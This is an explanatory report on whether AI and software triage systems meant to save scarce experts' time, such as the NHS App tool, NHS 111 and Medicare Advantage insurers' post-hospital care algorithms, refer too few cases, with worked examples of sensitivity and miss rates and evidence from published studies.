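# AI systems deployed to reduce demand on scarce experts: do they refer too few cases, and how to measure and correct it

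## What these systems do and what counts as under-referral

Health services, insurers and social media companies use AI systems to sort requests that would otherwise all go to a scarce professional, such as a doctor, a nurse who reviews insurance claims or a moderator who reads reported posts. The system passes some requests to the professional and settles the rest. Every request it settles saves expert time, which is often the reason for buying it. But if it settles a request that a professional should have seen, a patient may go untreated or a threat may stay online. Under-referral means, roughly, passing on too few requests, and the worry is that systems deployed to save expert time are more likely to do this.

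In this report, a *request* is one case that someone submits to the system, such as a call, an application for an insurer to cover a treatment, or a report of a post. The *expert* is the scarce professional whose time the buyer wants to save. A *referral* passes a request to an expert. A *closed request* is one that ends without an expert's judgement, and a *miss* is a closed request that needed an expert.

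### The NHS App

England's National Health Service (NHS) plans to add such a system, an AI triage tool, to the NHS App. NHS England, the body that runs the service, announced the plan in July 2026 in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. The tool will ask patients questions that change with their answers, then either direct them to a service or give clinicians the information they need to set priorities. The service may be an appointment with a general practitioner (GP, the British family doctor), a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or advice on self-care. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028.

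Three in four people in England have the NHS App and 27% use it every month, according to Clow and Hope's *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* (2026). Another triage tool, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, was already open to more than a million patients through the app in April, according to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026).

NHS England gives most prominence to getting patients to "the right care, first time", and its chief executive, Jim Mackey, expects this to get the people most in need of a GP an appointment sooner. A second aim is to reduce demand. Clow and Hope list "helping to safely divert and reduce avoidable demand" among the benefits to the NHS, and they estimate that 40% of people who go to a GP or an emergency department could be served elsewhere. Clow, NHS England's digital products director, told a conference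 in March 2026 that the demand is here to stay and that "the money isn't there" to meet it in the old ways, according to *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand* in Pulse, a trade magazine for GPs. Suppliers advertise similar benefits, and one listing for AI triage on the British government's Digital Marketplace offers less administrative work and control of demand at peak periods.

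A *load target* is a stated goal, measure or payment that rewards fewer referrals or less expert time. Clow and Hope's goal is a load target, but the words "safely" and "avoidable" limit it to requests that needed no expert. In the trial, at a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, 29% fewer people queued on the phone and satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had simply moved from the telephone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. The 29% figure therefore does not show that the tool saved any doctor's time, nor does it measure how many patients the tool sent to a pharmacy when they needed a doctor. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* reported that health leaders also find the evidence on productivity thin.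 The UK government's *Impact statement* (2026) on its ten-year health plan lists digital exclusion, undetected software errors and over-reliance on automation among the technology's risks, but its chapter on digital reform contains no estimate of missed cases.

People sometimes use "triage" and "demand management" interchangeably, although triage specifically means ranking requests by urgency, as Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, the protocol for an evaluation by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe. A tool that only ranks requests still leaves experts to answer all of them. To reduce demand, a tool has to close some requests without passing them to an expert.

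### Who the expert is, and which decision spends expert time

In triage, the expert is a clinician, usually a GP or a nurse, and each referral uses some of that clinician's time. Advising the patient to rest at home closes the request. Sending the patient to a pharmacy also counts here as closing it, because the pharmacist is not the professional whose time the buyer wanted to save. If the pharmacist then has to send the patient back to the GP, the result is *load shifting*, which means saving one group's time by adding work for another group, or for the same group later.

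Shaw and colleagues report that final decisions in the NHS's AI-assisted triage are still subject to human review, and Clow and Hope promise clinical review in the app. If a clinician properly considers every recommendation, the system closes nothing by itself, though it can still cause harm through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A clinician who approves a long list of recommendations at a glance has not given an expert's judgement on each. But proper review takes expert time, so a buyer who wants to save that time has a reason to make the review quicker or limit it to fewer requests.

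Prior authorization is an insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay. The expert here is the nurse or doctor who reviews applications, and an automated system can save that person's time by either approving or denying an application itself. Denials also reduce the use of care, and therefore the insurer's spending. An insurer that only wanted to save reviewers' time could approve everything, so a high rate of automatic denials suggests a different motive, or at least an additional one. A wrong denial can also leave the patient without treatment, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

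In content moderation, the expert is a trained human moderator. Software can remove a reported post or leave it up without taking any of the moderator's time. Either action can be a miss, because leaving up a threat harms its target and removing a permitted post harms its author. A triage service can be more cautious by sending more people to a doctor, but a platform has no equally safe default other than referring the post to a moderator.

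### A worked example

Suppose that a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 need an expert. The system refers 1,500, and these include 160 of the 200.

| | Needed an expert | Did not need an expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 160 | 1,340 | 1,500 |
| Closed | 40 | 8,460 | 8,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of requests needing an expert that the system refers (160 of 200, or 80%). The *miss rate* is the share of those requests that it closes instead (40 of 200, or 20%). *Specificity* is the share of requests not needing an expert that the system closes (8,460 of 9,800, or 86.3%). The system refers the other 1,340 needlessly, which is *over-referral*. *Negative predictive value* is the share of closed requests that the system was right to close (8,460 of 8,500, or 99.5%), which leaves 4.7 misses per 1,000 closed requests.

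A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.5% of closed requests were closed correctly, and a patients' group could reply, also truthfully, that one in five people who needed an expert did not get one. The figures differ so much because few requests need an expert. Only the first figure changes if the system moves to a service where need is more common. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests there need an expert, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, misses rise from 4.7 to about 25 per 1,000 closed requests, while the share of people needing an expert whom the system misses stays at 20%.

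Accuracy, the share of all requests that the system handles correctly, is a poor measure of under-referral. In the example, it is 86.2% (160 plus 8,460, out of 10,000). A system that referred nobody would miss all 200 requests that needed an expert, but its accuracy would be 98% because the other 9,800 needed none.

The numbers are invented, but a sensitivity of 80% is plausible. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Triage in Primary Care* that controlled evaluations of AI triage often find sensitivities above 75%. Most of those evaluations used past records, written case descriptions or hospital patients. None of the 22 studies in a review they cite tested AI triage on real patients' data in routine general practice, the setting of the NHS App. Meanwhile, online requests to English GP practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025.

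The table is based on knowing which 200 requests needed an expert. In practice this is hard to find out, because nobody routinely reviews closed requests. It also depends on what "need" means. A person with chest pain whose heart turns out to be healthy still needed a doctor, because nobody could have known that beforehand. Need therefore has to be defined by what the request showed at the time, and the people deploying the system have to state how much risk is enough to count as need.

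### Error, rationing, delay and under-referral

*Under-referral* means referring fewer requests than the deployment's own stated standard of need requires. The standard might require referring anyone with at least a 1% chance of needing a doctor, or it might cap the miss rate. Suppose the service in the example had a stated limit of 5% on its miss rate. That would allow 10 misses, but the system makes 40, so it under-refers even though it sends experts more than seven times as many requests as needed an expert. Without a stated standard, a critic can still call the misses harmful but has no agreed level to hold the service to.

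Ordinary error is the part of the miss rate that would remain if experts were plentiful. Symptom checkers, which give health advice directly to the public, are right in roughly 48% to 90% of cases, according to Shaw and colleagues, and their mistakes include recommending both too much care and too little. Alamoudi and colleagues use the phrase "feeling pressure in chest" to show how language software can recognise angina. Software that fails to recognise it may recommend an antacid, and would do so however many doctors were free. But a designer can also decide what the software does when it is unsure. Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111, England's urgent-care advice service, may send people to a higher level of care than they need as a precaution when information is limited. A service told to reduce demand might instead recommend less care when unsure, and its failure to recognise angina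 would then do more damage. A single missed case is not enough to tell whether the cause was ordinary error or a design meant to reduce demand.

Rationing is different because someone has decided on it openly. The UK government (2025) announced in its ten-year plan that automated information, digital advice, specialist input and follow-up at the patient's request would replace two-thirds of outpatient appointments. A patient who would once have seen a consultant and now gets advice through the app may have good reason to complain, but the complaint is about the policy. The government's impact statement makes follow-up at the patient's request the standard approach for "clinically appropriate" pathways, so whether a patient should be on one depends on medical need. The announced policy therefore does not cover software that moves a patient who needs regular checks onto that pathway, or a supplier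 who quietly changes a setting so that the software finds fewer patients in need. The supplier's change would present a budget decision to patients as a medical one.

Delay can do the same harm as a miss even when the system has referred the patient. Clow and Hope illustrate the app with an invented user, Alex, a 39-year-old ex-smoker with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and a cough that has been getting worse for four weeks. In their prototype, the app refers him for diagnostic tests and prompts him to book. They also report that only 65% of NHS patients start treatment within 18 weeks, and if Alex waits months, the cause is limited capacity. But if the app refers him and marks the cough as routine when it is urgent, that is *under-triage*, assigning a lower urgency than the condition warrants. The request is still open, so it is not a miss, but an expert may see it too late to help. Counting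 referrals alone would not detect this failure, but a standard that sets a time limit as well as a destination would.

Delay is also the best argument for these systems. In the example, the 1,340 people who did not need an expert wait in the same queue as the 160 who did. Shortening that queue helps the 160, so a load target is not wrong in itself.

### What the evidence has to show

Every system that closes requests will miss some that needed an expert, so even a large count of misses doesn't show that the target for saving expert time caused them. To show that, we need to know whether the target adds misses beyond those any system would make on the same requests.

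Suppose the buyer in the example asks the supplier to cut referrals from 1,500 to 1,000. The supplier raises the *referral threshold*, the estimated probability of need above which the system refers a request, and the system now catches 140 of the 200.

| | Original system | Higher threshold | Refers nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Misses | 40 | 60 | 200 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 30% | 100% |
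| Misses per 1,000 closed requests | 4.7 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 90.8% | 98% |

The target caused 20 of the 60 misses, and the other 40 would have happened without it. Accuracy still rose, because it counts every error equally and the target also prevented 480 needless referrals. A buyer who tracked only referrals and accuracy would see both improve. However, a fall in referrals doesn't prove harm, because a better model might refer 1,000 requests and still catch at least 160 of the 200 that needed referral.

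A load target could affect referrals in ways other than through the threshold. Shaw and colleagues describe AI triage systems that use the service's capacity as an input, along with the patient's request and medical record. Using capacity to choose an appointment slot is fairly harmless. But if it also affects the estimate of urgency, the same symptoms could lead to a referral on a quiet day and self-care advice on a busy one, even though no one changed a setting. A service can also lose people before they make a request. Shaw and colleagues warn of hidden barriers in digital access that effectively keep some patients out. A person who gives up on the form isn't counted in the table, so the miss rate would not include them.

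Attributing misses to a load target therefore requires counting misses among the same kind of requests with and without the target. NHS England has published no such comparison for the app. Shaw and colleagues expect to finish their evaluation by the end of January 2027, but they designed it to examine how AI triage works in practice and how to introduce it well, rather than to measure how many patients it misses.

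## What telephone and online triage services show

Health services sorted patients by telephone long before they could use AI, and their records show what happens to urgent cases when a service also tries to save clinicians' time. Much of the evidence comes from NHS 111, which people in England ring about urgent problems that are not emergencies. The service is partly meant to limit demand on clinicians. One of its aims is to reduce the need for patients to see a GP or go to an emergency department, according to HSSIB's *NHS 111’s response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, a 2022 report by England's official investigator of health-care safety. Its software, NHS Pathways, follows a fixed set of linked questions and does not learn from data, so an AI tool may make different mistakes, but it has to make the same decision about which patients to refer.

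### How NHS 111 sorts its callers

A call handler with no clinical training reads out questions from NHS Pathways and enters the answers. The system checks for life-threatening symptoms first, then for less serious ones, until it reaches a recommendation such as an ambulance, a GP within a few hours or care at home. It does not diagnose. NHS 111 takes more than 50,000 calls a day. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 24% go directly to emergency care, 8% go to a GP, dentist or pharmacy, and 15% end with self-care advice. About half go to a local urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, rings the patient back, reassesses the case and may raise or lower the urgency.

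The expert at the first step is therefore the nurse. If the handler advises a caller to stay at home without a nurse's assessment, the call is a closed request and may be a miss. If a nurse wrongly lowers the urgency, the error is under-triage, because a clinician has judged the case. The result can be the same for the patient, since the nurse also controls access to GPs and hospitals, whose time NHS 111 aims to save.

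The first step refers far more people than need urgent care. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues compared the two steps in 98,946 calls (*Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, 2023). Nurses lowered the urgency in 74% and raised it in 12%. NHS Pathways had recommended care within one or two hours in 71% of the calls. Nurses lowered the urgency of 92% of the 36,424 calls it had rated as needing care within one hour, and moved 17% to the lowest level, which covers self-care and advice to contact a different service.

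Nurses can be wrong to lower the urgency, so these figures alone do not prove that the software referred too many people, but hospital records also suggest that it did. In the 2025 study, Sexton and colleagues found that 20.8% of callers whom the first step rated as needing care within two hours went to an emergency department in the next day, compared with 46% of callers to whom nurses gave that rating. Part of the gap is probably due to patients following the advice of the nurse, who spoke to them last.

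A service meant to reduce demand can therefore still use software that over-refers. The software probably does so because the call handler has no clinical training, cannot see the patient and can turn to a nurse. An independent group of clinicians also oversees the questions in NHS Pathways, so the people who want to reduce demand do not control the threshold alone. Sexton and colleagues concluded that the first step creates so much avoidable work that they could not recommend it as a standalone service.

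The first step also rates some calls as less urgent than they are. Of the 11,263 calls it had rated as needing care within 24 hours, nurses upgraded 1,055 to an emergency or to care within two hours. For callers who never reach a nurse, the best evidence is *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021), which matched adults' calls from 2013 to 2017 with emergency department records. Of the patients whom NHS 111 had advised to look after themselves, 11% went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Staff there judged 88% of this group to have urgent needs, and 37% were admitted to hospital. Some will have got worse after the call, so not all of them had been given the wrong advice.

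### Where urgency falls, under-triage rises

NHS 111 saves most of its hospital and GP time at the second step, where nurses lower the urgency of three calls in four. If saving time leads to missed urgent cases, most of them should occur at this step. The 2025 study by Sexton and colleagues tested this by linking the same 98,946 calls to hospital records. The calls came from three providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. Within 24 hours of the nurse's call, 20,745 patients (21%) went to an emergency department, were admitted to hospital, or both.

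The researchers treated each urgency level as a test of whether a patient needed hospital care. With "care within six hours" as the cut-off, each patient who was rated less urgent but went to hospital lowers the test's sensitivity.

| | Call handler with NHS Pathways | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for emergency attendance, cut-off six hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Sensitivity for inpatient admission, cut-off six hours | 94.1% | 81.5% |
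| Specificity for emergency attendance, cut-off one hour | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Patients in immediate or very urgent need on arrival who had a rating below six hours' urgency | 159 (5.3%) | 493 (16.4%) |

The nurses were much better than the call handlers at recognising who did not need hospital, but they missed about three times as many of those who did. Among inpatients, the share rated below the cut-off rose from 5.9% at the call handlers' step to 18.5% at the nurses'. The last row is more informative, because emergency staff judged those 3,003 patients face to face, whatever NHS 111 had advised. Call handlers had put 7 of them in the lowest category, and nurses had put 202 there.

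The comparison is unfair to the nurses. The data contain only calls that went through both steps, most of which reached a nurse because the software had already rated them as urgent. Callers whom the software sent home directly are left out, including the urgent cases it missed. The study shows that urgent patients lose priority at the second step, but not which step fails more patients overall.

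Sexton and colleagues found possible under-triage in 1,725 calls, or 1.7% of the total, but this count does not show how much harm followed. Of the patients who entered hospital after a low rating, 63% left within a day, and a few of those had come for planned treatment. Others may have become worse after the call, and patients rated "same-day care" are still seen. However, the count misses patients who stayed at home as advised and reached hospital after the 24-hour limit, as well as those who died at home, who would not appear in hospital records.

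The best predictor of possible under-triage was which nurse took the call. The odds of giving a low rating to someone who then entered hospital were 16 times as high for a nurse near the top of the range as for one near the bottom. The odds at one provider were 5.6 times those at another. They were 1.7 times as high between midnight and 6 a.m. as in the afternoon, and 1.7 times as high in calls under five minutes as in calls of ten to fifteen minutes. The patient's sex and the deprivation of the area made no clear difference.

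Calls may be short because the service is under pressure to get through its list, which would also explain the tired staff, or because the patients sounded well. The study had no data on targets, queues or pay that could separate these explanations, but it does show that different staff using identical software applied very different thresholds. Training also matters. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) compared professions in Denmark, and Sexton and colleagues conclude from this work that nurses under-triage less than GPs but over-triage more. GPs, who are better able to recognise a harmless case, also seem more willing to risk assuming that a case is harmless.

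### NHS 111 during the pandemic

In early 2020 the government told people with symptoms of COVID-19 to use NHS 111 and stay away from GPs and hospitals. It planned to manage patients at home where possible and safe, to relieve GPs and emergency departments and limit the spread of infection. Weekly calls rose from 300,000–350,000 to 800,000 during March. One of the principles listed with the first COVID-19 questions in NHS Pathways was to direct most of the population to self-care or isolation advice "when appropriate and safe to do so". This is the clearest example in the service's history of triage under an explicit instruction to reduce demand on doctors.

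NHS England set up a separate COVID-19 line, for which private companies recruited nearly 6,000 call handlers. Its questions did not cover other illnesses, such as diabetes, and callers reached a clinician only if they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual daily activities. The service was modelled on an influenza plan, and HSSIB found that it adapted too slowly once COVID-19 turned out to be a different kind of disease. The high threshold for reaching a clinician was therefore partly a medical mistake about a new virus, which a service with unlimited doctors might also have made.

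Other changes had more to do with capacity. Until 30 March, handlers told callers who did not need to see anyone that the problem could be "safely looked after at home". The new script justified the advice by the service's needs instead of the patient's symptoms, telling callers that "the NHS needs the problem to be managed at home". According to the accompanying document, more people would have to go to home care as the situation escalated. Families told HSSIB that messages like this discouraged people from ringing again when they got worse.

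The same update limited ambulance referrals. NHS England's central ambulance team asked for a switch that sent the two less urgent categories of ambulance call to a clinician first, and services could turn it on only when NHS England advised it. This check is a sensible way to save ambulances and keeps an expert in the decision, but it means that patients who have already passed the software's threshold must pass a second one. Ali was a 66-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure. He or his wife rang three times in four days. On the third call the software recommended an ambulance, subject to a clinician's check, and the clinician who rang back decided that he should stay at home. He collapsed later that day, and paramedics declared him dead when they arrived. Nobody can know whether the ambulance the software recommended would have saved him. HSSIB does not report how many ambulances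 the switch saved or how many patients became worse after losing one.

HSSIB traced the calls of four people, including Ali, who all died after being advised to stay at home. The investigators chose the four from families who had come forward with concerns, so the cases show how the service could fail but not how often it did. Clinicians said the threshold for seeing a patient or admitting one to hospital had probably risen, but the investigators found no document ordering this. They concluded that nobody had worked out how much risk was acceptable in the system.

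HSSIB asked how many callers had received each recommendation, which might have settled the matter, but the figures it got were inaccurate and left out the COVID-19 line. The number of NHS 111 callers given no recommendation to use another service was 75% higher in March 2020 than in March 2019. It is unclear whether their share of callers also rose, because accounts differ on how many calls the service answered. HSSIB put it at around half of 3 million, while an NHS spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *Covid vulnerable not always assessed by NHS 111 early in pandemic* put it at more than 2 million.

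One region has a proper measurement. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire and nearby areas between 18 March and 29 June 2020 with symptoms that suggested COVID-19. They linked each patient's first call to death and hospital records, and counted patients as needing urgent care if they died or needed support for the lungs, heart or kidneys within 30 days. For these patients, they counted an ambulance or an assessment within four hours as a correct response.

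Of the 1,200 patients with a serious outcome, triage gave 890 an urgent response and 310 a less urgent one, a sensitivity of 74.2%. Specificity was 61.5%. Negative predictive value was 98.7%, so 1.3% of the callers with a less urgent recommendation died or needed organ support. Most of the 310 were still due to be assessed, but not urgently, so triage delayed more of them than it turned away. About 85 were among the 12,925 callers told to look after themselves.

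Marincowitz and colleagues point out that triage tools in emergency departments perform about as well, and that 74% may be the best achievable by telephone. They also estimate that without telephone triage the region would have needed about 61 more ambulances or urgent assessments a day per million people. They had no comparable group of callers from a service without the pressure, so we cannot tell how many of the 310 were due to the load target.

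The study contains a rough comparison between two thresholds, because in June 2020 the region moved to a later version of NHS Pathways that also took account of loss of taste or smell.

| | 18 March to 2 June | From 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | 36,124 | 4,137 |
| Share with an urgent response | 38% | 49% |
| Miss rate | 27% | 14% |
| Specificity | 62.7% | 51.5% |

The later version gave more callers an urgent response, and the share of callers who needed one but didn't get it fell by about half. Only 98 callers in the second period had a serious outcome, and the epidemic had changed by then, so the software may not explain all of the improvement. But a lower threshold would produce both changes, fewer missed cases and more referrals.

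Misses were also more common among repeat callers. Among patients with a serious outcome, the odds of a low rating were four times as high for those who called three or more times as for those who called once. The service could count calls with no extra effort, but it was not giving repeat calls enough weight.

### Why the safety figures are so far apart

The measured safety of telephone triage has varied with the patients studied. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) cites a systematic review of out-of-hours services that found triage safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with urgent problems, and 46% in tests with high-risk simulated patients. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell triage software, but the review was independent of them.

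The first and last figures are compatible because the figure for all callers mostly reflects how few of them were in danger. If 5% of callers have a high-risk problem and triage handles 46% of these safely, the other 54% make up 2.7% of all callers. Triage is then safe for 97.3% of callers, provided it handles everyone else correctly.

The middle figure needs a different explanation, because it too concerns urgent patients. Real emergencies are often obvious, and a frightened caller volunteers the important facts, but researchers who write test cases can make them hard. They also know the right answer in advance. Researchers who study real patients usually find an error only if something bad happens afterwards, and most patients whose urgency was underestimated recover anyway.

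A Dutch study shows how much case design matters. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), people trained to pose as patients or parents made 357 calls to 17 centres, and no centre detected them. The call handlers chose the right level of care in 58% of calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%.

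Six of the seven cases came in pairs that differed in a single answer. In one pair, a parent rang about a vomiting child. In the urgent version, the child had hit his head that afternoon, but the parent mentioned this only if the handler asked. Handlers asked on average 21% of the questions that a panel of GPs considered obligatory. They gave the right advice in 2% of the head-injury calls and 96% of the calls about the harmless version, where they scored well because they told nearly everyone to stay at home. Across the three urgent cases, they invited the caller to the centre in 17 of 153 calls.

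Those 153 calls were 43% of the total, so the test could not have produced a rate of underestimation much above 43%. The published figures do not quite agree, since 136 missed visits out of 357 calls is 38%, not 41%. The results show that handlers who ask few questions will miss patients whose danger is not obvious, and that a high score on harmless cases can conceal this. The 41% is not an estimate of how often Dutch centres underestimate real callers, because no case called for an ambulance or a home visit and every urgent case depended on a hidden fact. GPs missed some of these patients too. They rang back six callers who had a fever and had mentioned taking malaria tablets, and told four of them to look after themselves.

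The studies agree better once one looks only at people who needed urgent care and asks what share got too low a rating.

| Source | Who counted as needing urgent care | Share with too low a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton and colleagues, call handlers | Inpatients within 24 hours | 5.9% |
| Review in Nguyen and colleagues | Real patients with urgent problems | 11% |
| Sexton and colleagues, nurses | Inpatients within 24 hours | 18.5% |
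| Marincowitz and colleagues | Death or organ support within 30 days | 25.8% |
| Review in Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated high-risk patients | 54% |
| Derkx and colleagues | Simulated patients who needed a visit that evening | 89% |

The range is still wide, in large part because the studies define need differently. Marincowitz and colleagues found a sensitivity of 81.4% when they counted only outcomes in the first three days. Counting later outcomes can lower sensitivity because a caller who will be gravely ill in four weeks may sound well today. None of these studies compared similar callers with and without a load target. The Dutch handlers' habit of sending people home could reflect a culture of protecting doctors' evenings, but it could also reflect haste or poor training, and the researchers did not examine targets.

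### Whether demand fell

NHS England introduced NHS 111 Online partly to take calls away from the NHS 111 telephone line. Patients answer similar questions on a website or app. *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) compared call numbers before and after the online service opened in 18 of 38 areas. For every 1,000 online contacts, telephone triage rose by 1.3%, with a margin of error that included no change. Recommendations to attend emergency and urgent care rose by between 4.2% and 6.7%. The telephone staff noticed no difference in their work. Running both services costs more than running the telephone line alone unless at least 38% of callers move online.

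The areas had no comparison group, and the service was new, so other causes may have hidden a saving. Online users were more likely than callers to report no contact with any health service in the next seven days (31% against 16%). The website may have met these users' needs, or they may have given up or been less ill to begin with. Online users were also less likely than callers to say they had followed the advice in full.

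NHS 111 Online advises few people to manage the problem themselves. In April 2024, this was the outcome of 8% of about 662,000 completed sessions, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service in England*. Another 10% ended with an ambulance and 11% with emergency treatment. Software this cautious can do little to reduce the number of patients who need a professional, though it can direct them to a different one.

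Evidence from general practice is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial. ESTEEM recruited 21,000 patients who had asked for a same-day appointment at 42 English practices. Researchers randomly assigned each practice to carry on as usual, have a GP ring patients back, or have a nurse do so using Odyssey, the software that the nurses in north-west England also used. According to the trial's protocol, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of telephone triage of patients requesting same day consultations*, the researchers planned to compare workload, cost, safety and patients' experience over four weeks.

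Both kinds of triage increased the number of contacts with primary care over 28 days, counting the triage call itself. *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research* reports that only 12% of patients in the nurse group had a single contact. For most patients, then, the call added a step before the care they would have had anyway. Nurse triage may still have freed some GP time, which might suit a practice that is short of GPs but not of nurses. However, this moves work from GPs to nurses rather than reducing the total, and the trial gave no evidence that it lowered NHS costs. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* reached a similar conclusion about workload in practices where a doctor spoke to every patient by telephone before offering an appointment.

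Services that set out to reduce demand have often referred generously and saved little. These results are evidence against the simplest worry about load targets, which is that they lead directly to too few referrals. They also suggest that pressure to refer less will come later, from buyers who have paid for triage and seen no saving. Those buyers can accept the result or ask for a higher referral threshold, and a service can rewrite its questions and scripts quickly, as NHS 111 did in March 2020. Symptom checkers may already have moved toward referring less. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which these programs made nearly three over-triage errors for every under-triage error in 2015, and about equal numbers of each in 2020.

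Demand can also fall because people give up. In 2022 nearly 3.7 million callers to NHS 111, or about 18%, hung up before they spoke to anyone, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call prior to triage*. Each of these calls saves a handler's time and perhaps a nurse's, but is not included in any miss rate.

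## What insurers' algorithms for care after hospital show

Unlike a telephone triage service, a health insurer that refuses a request saves the price of treatment, which is usually far more than the cost of the reviewer's time. The best-documented example is Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Lawsuits and press reports accuse the largest Medicare Advantage insurers of using software to cut off care for patients leaving hospital. Denials rose steeply at one of these insurers, but the evidence suggests that the rise had more to do with the wish to cut spending than with the software or the wish to save reviewers' time.

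### How a plan decides on a nursing or rehabilitation stay

The government pays a Medicare Advantage plan a fixed amount for each member, so the plan keeps what it does not spend on care. The plan must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers, but it can require prior authorization. Traditional Medicare rarely requires it outside WISeR, a new pilot that tests AI for prior authorization.

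Patients who are not ready to go home from hospital may go to one of three kinds of facility. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the average price that traditional Medicare paid for a stay in each in 2023. Skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or therapy, cost $16,000. Rehabilitation hospitals, which provide intensive therapy after a stroke, for example, cost $24,000. Long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions for more than 25 days on average, cost $43,000. A month of nursing visits at home costs about $1,900, so an insurer can save a great deal by sending a patient home instead.

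In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, UnitedHealth Group (2026) describes how its subsidiary naviHealth handles requests for these stays. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, reviews the request first and may approve it but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether the stay is medically necessary passes the request to a medical director, a physician, who decides. Once the patient is in the facility, naviHealth also reviews how long the plan should keep paying. It employs about 460 coordinators for new requests, 1,500 for patients already in a facility, and 122 medical directors. It does the same work for other insurers.

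naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others and gives a number of days, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry. For one patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, it projected 16.6 days on the basis of "similar patients". The patient's attorney said that naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

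This kind of forecast is useful for planning a discharge or ordering equipment for the home. It is a poor limit on care because some similar patients will need longer, and half of them would if the forecast were the median. The length of past stays in the database also depended partly on what insurers would pay for, so those stays may have been shorter than patients needed. UnitedHealth Group calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool" and denies that it makes coverage decisions.

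By this account, the software never denies care, and a physician considers every case that may end in a denial. A wrong denial would then be an expert's mistake rather than a miss. But if the physician signs whatever the software or the coordinator suggests, denying a patient who qualified for the stay counts as a miss.

### Denials at three insurers

The most detailed account of the insurers' conduct is *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth Group's insurance business), Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members.

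UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care after hospital in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period. Insurers had to report only the overall rate to the regulator, so nobody outside the company could see the rise in denials of care after hospital. Denial rates at the other two insurers changed differently.

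| Denial rate | UnitedHealthcare | Humana | CVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facilities, 2019 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| Nursing facilities, 2022 | 12.6% | 6.3% | 19.7% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals, 2019 | 43.6% | 55.4% | 39.3% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals, 2022 | 71.4% | 51.3% | 48.1% |
| Long-term care hospitals, 2019 | 53.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| Long-term care hospitals, 2022 | 83.7% | 61.4% | 72.5% |

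In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested what it called an auto authorization model. The model sorted requests for medical procedures into those that software could approve at once and those that staff had to review. It took into account how often the company denied the service, the risk of fraud or waste, and the labour an automatic approval would save. According to minutes from April 2021, the test produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. A month later a committee tentatively approved the model, although members worried about the cost of more manual reviews in the Medicare Advantage business.

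According to the minutes, the extra denials came from "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". This may be true, since a tool that helps reviewers find reasons against a treatment will lead to more correct denials, and nothing in the minutes suggests that the model made decisions in place of clinicians. But reviewers can also miss evidence in the patient's favour, and there is no mention of a check for that in the minutes the subcommittee quotes. The subcommittee also did not show that UnitedHealthcare used this model on requests for nursing facilities, so the model may have had no part in the rise from 8.7% to 22.7%.

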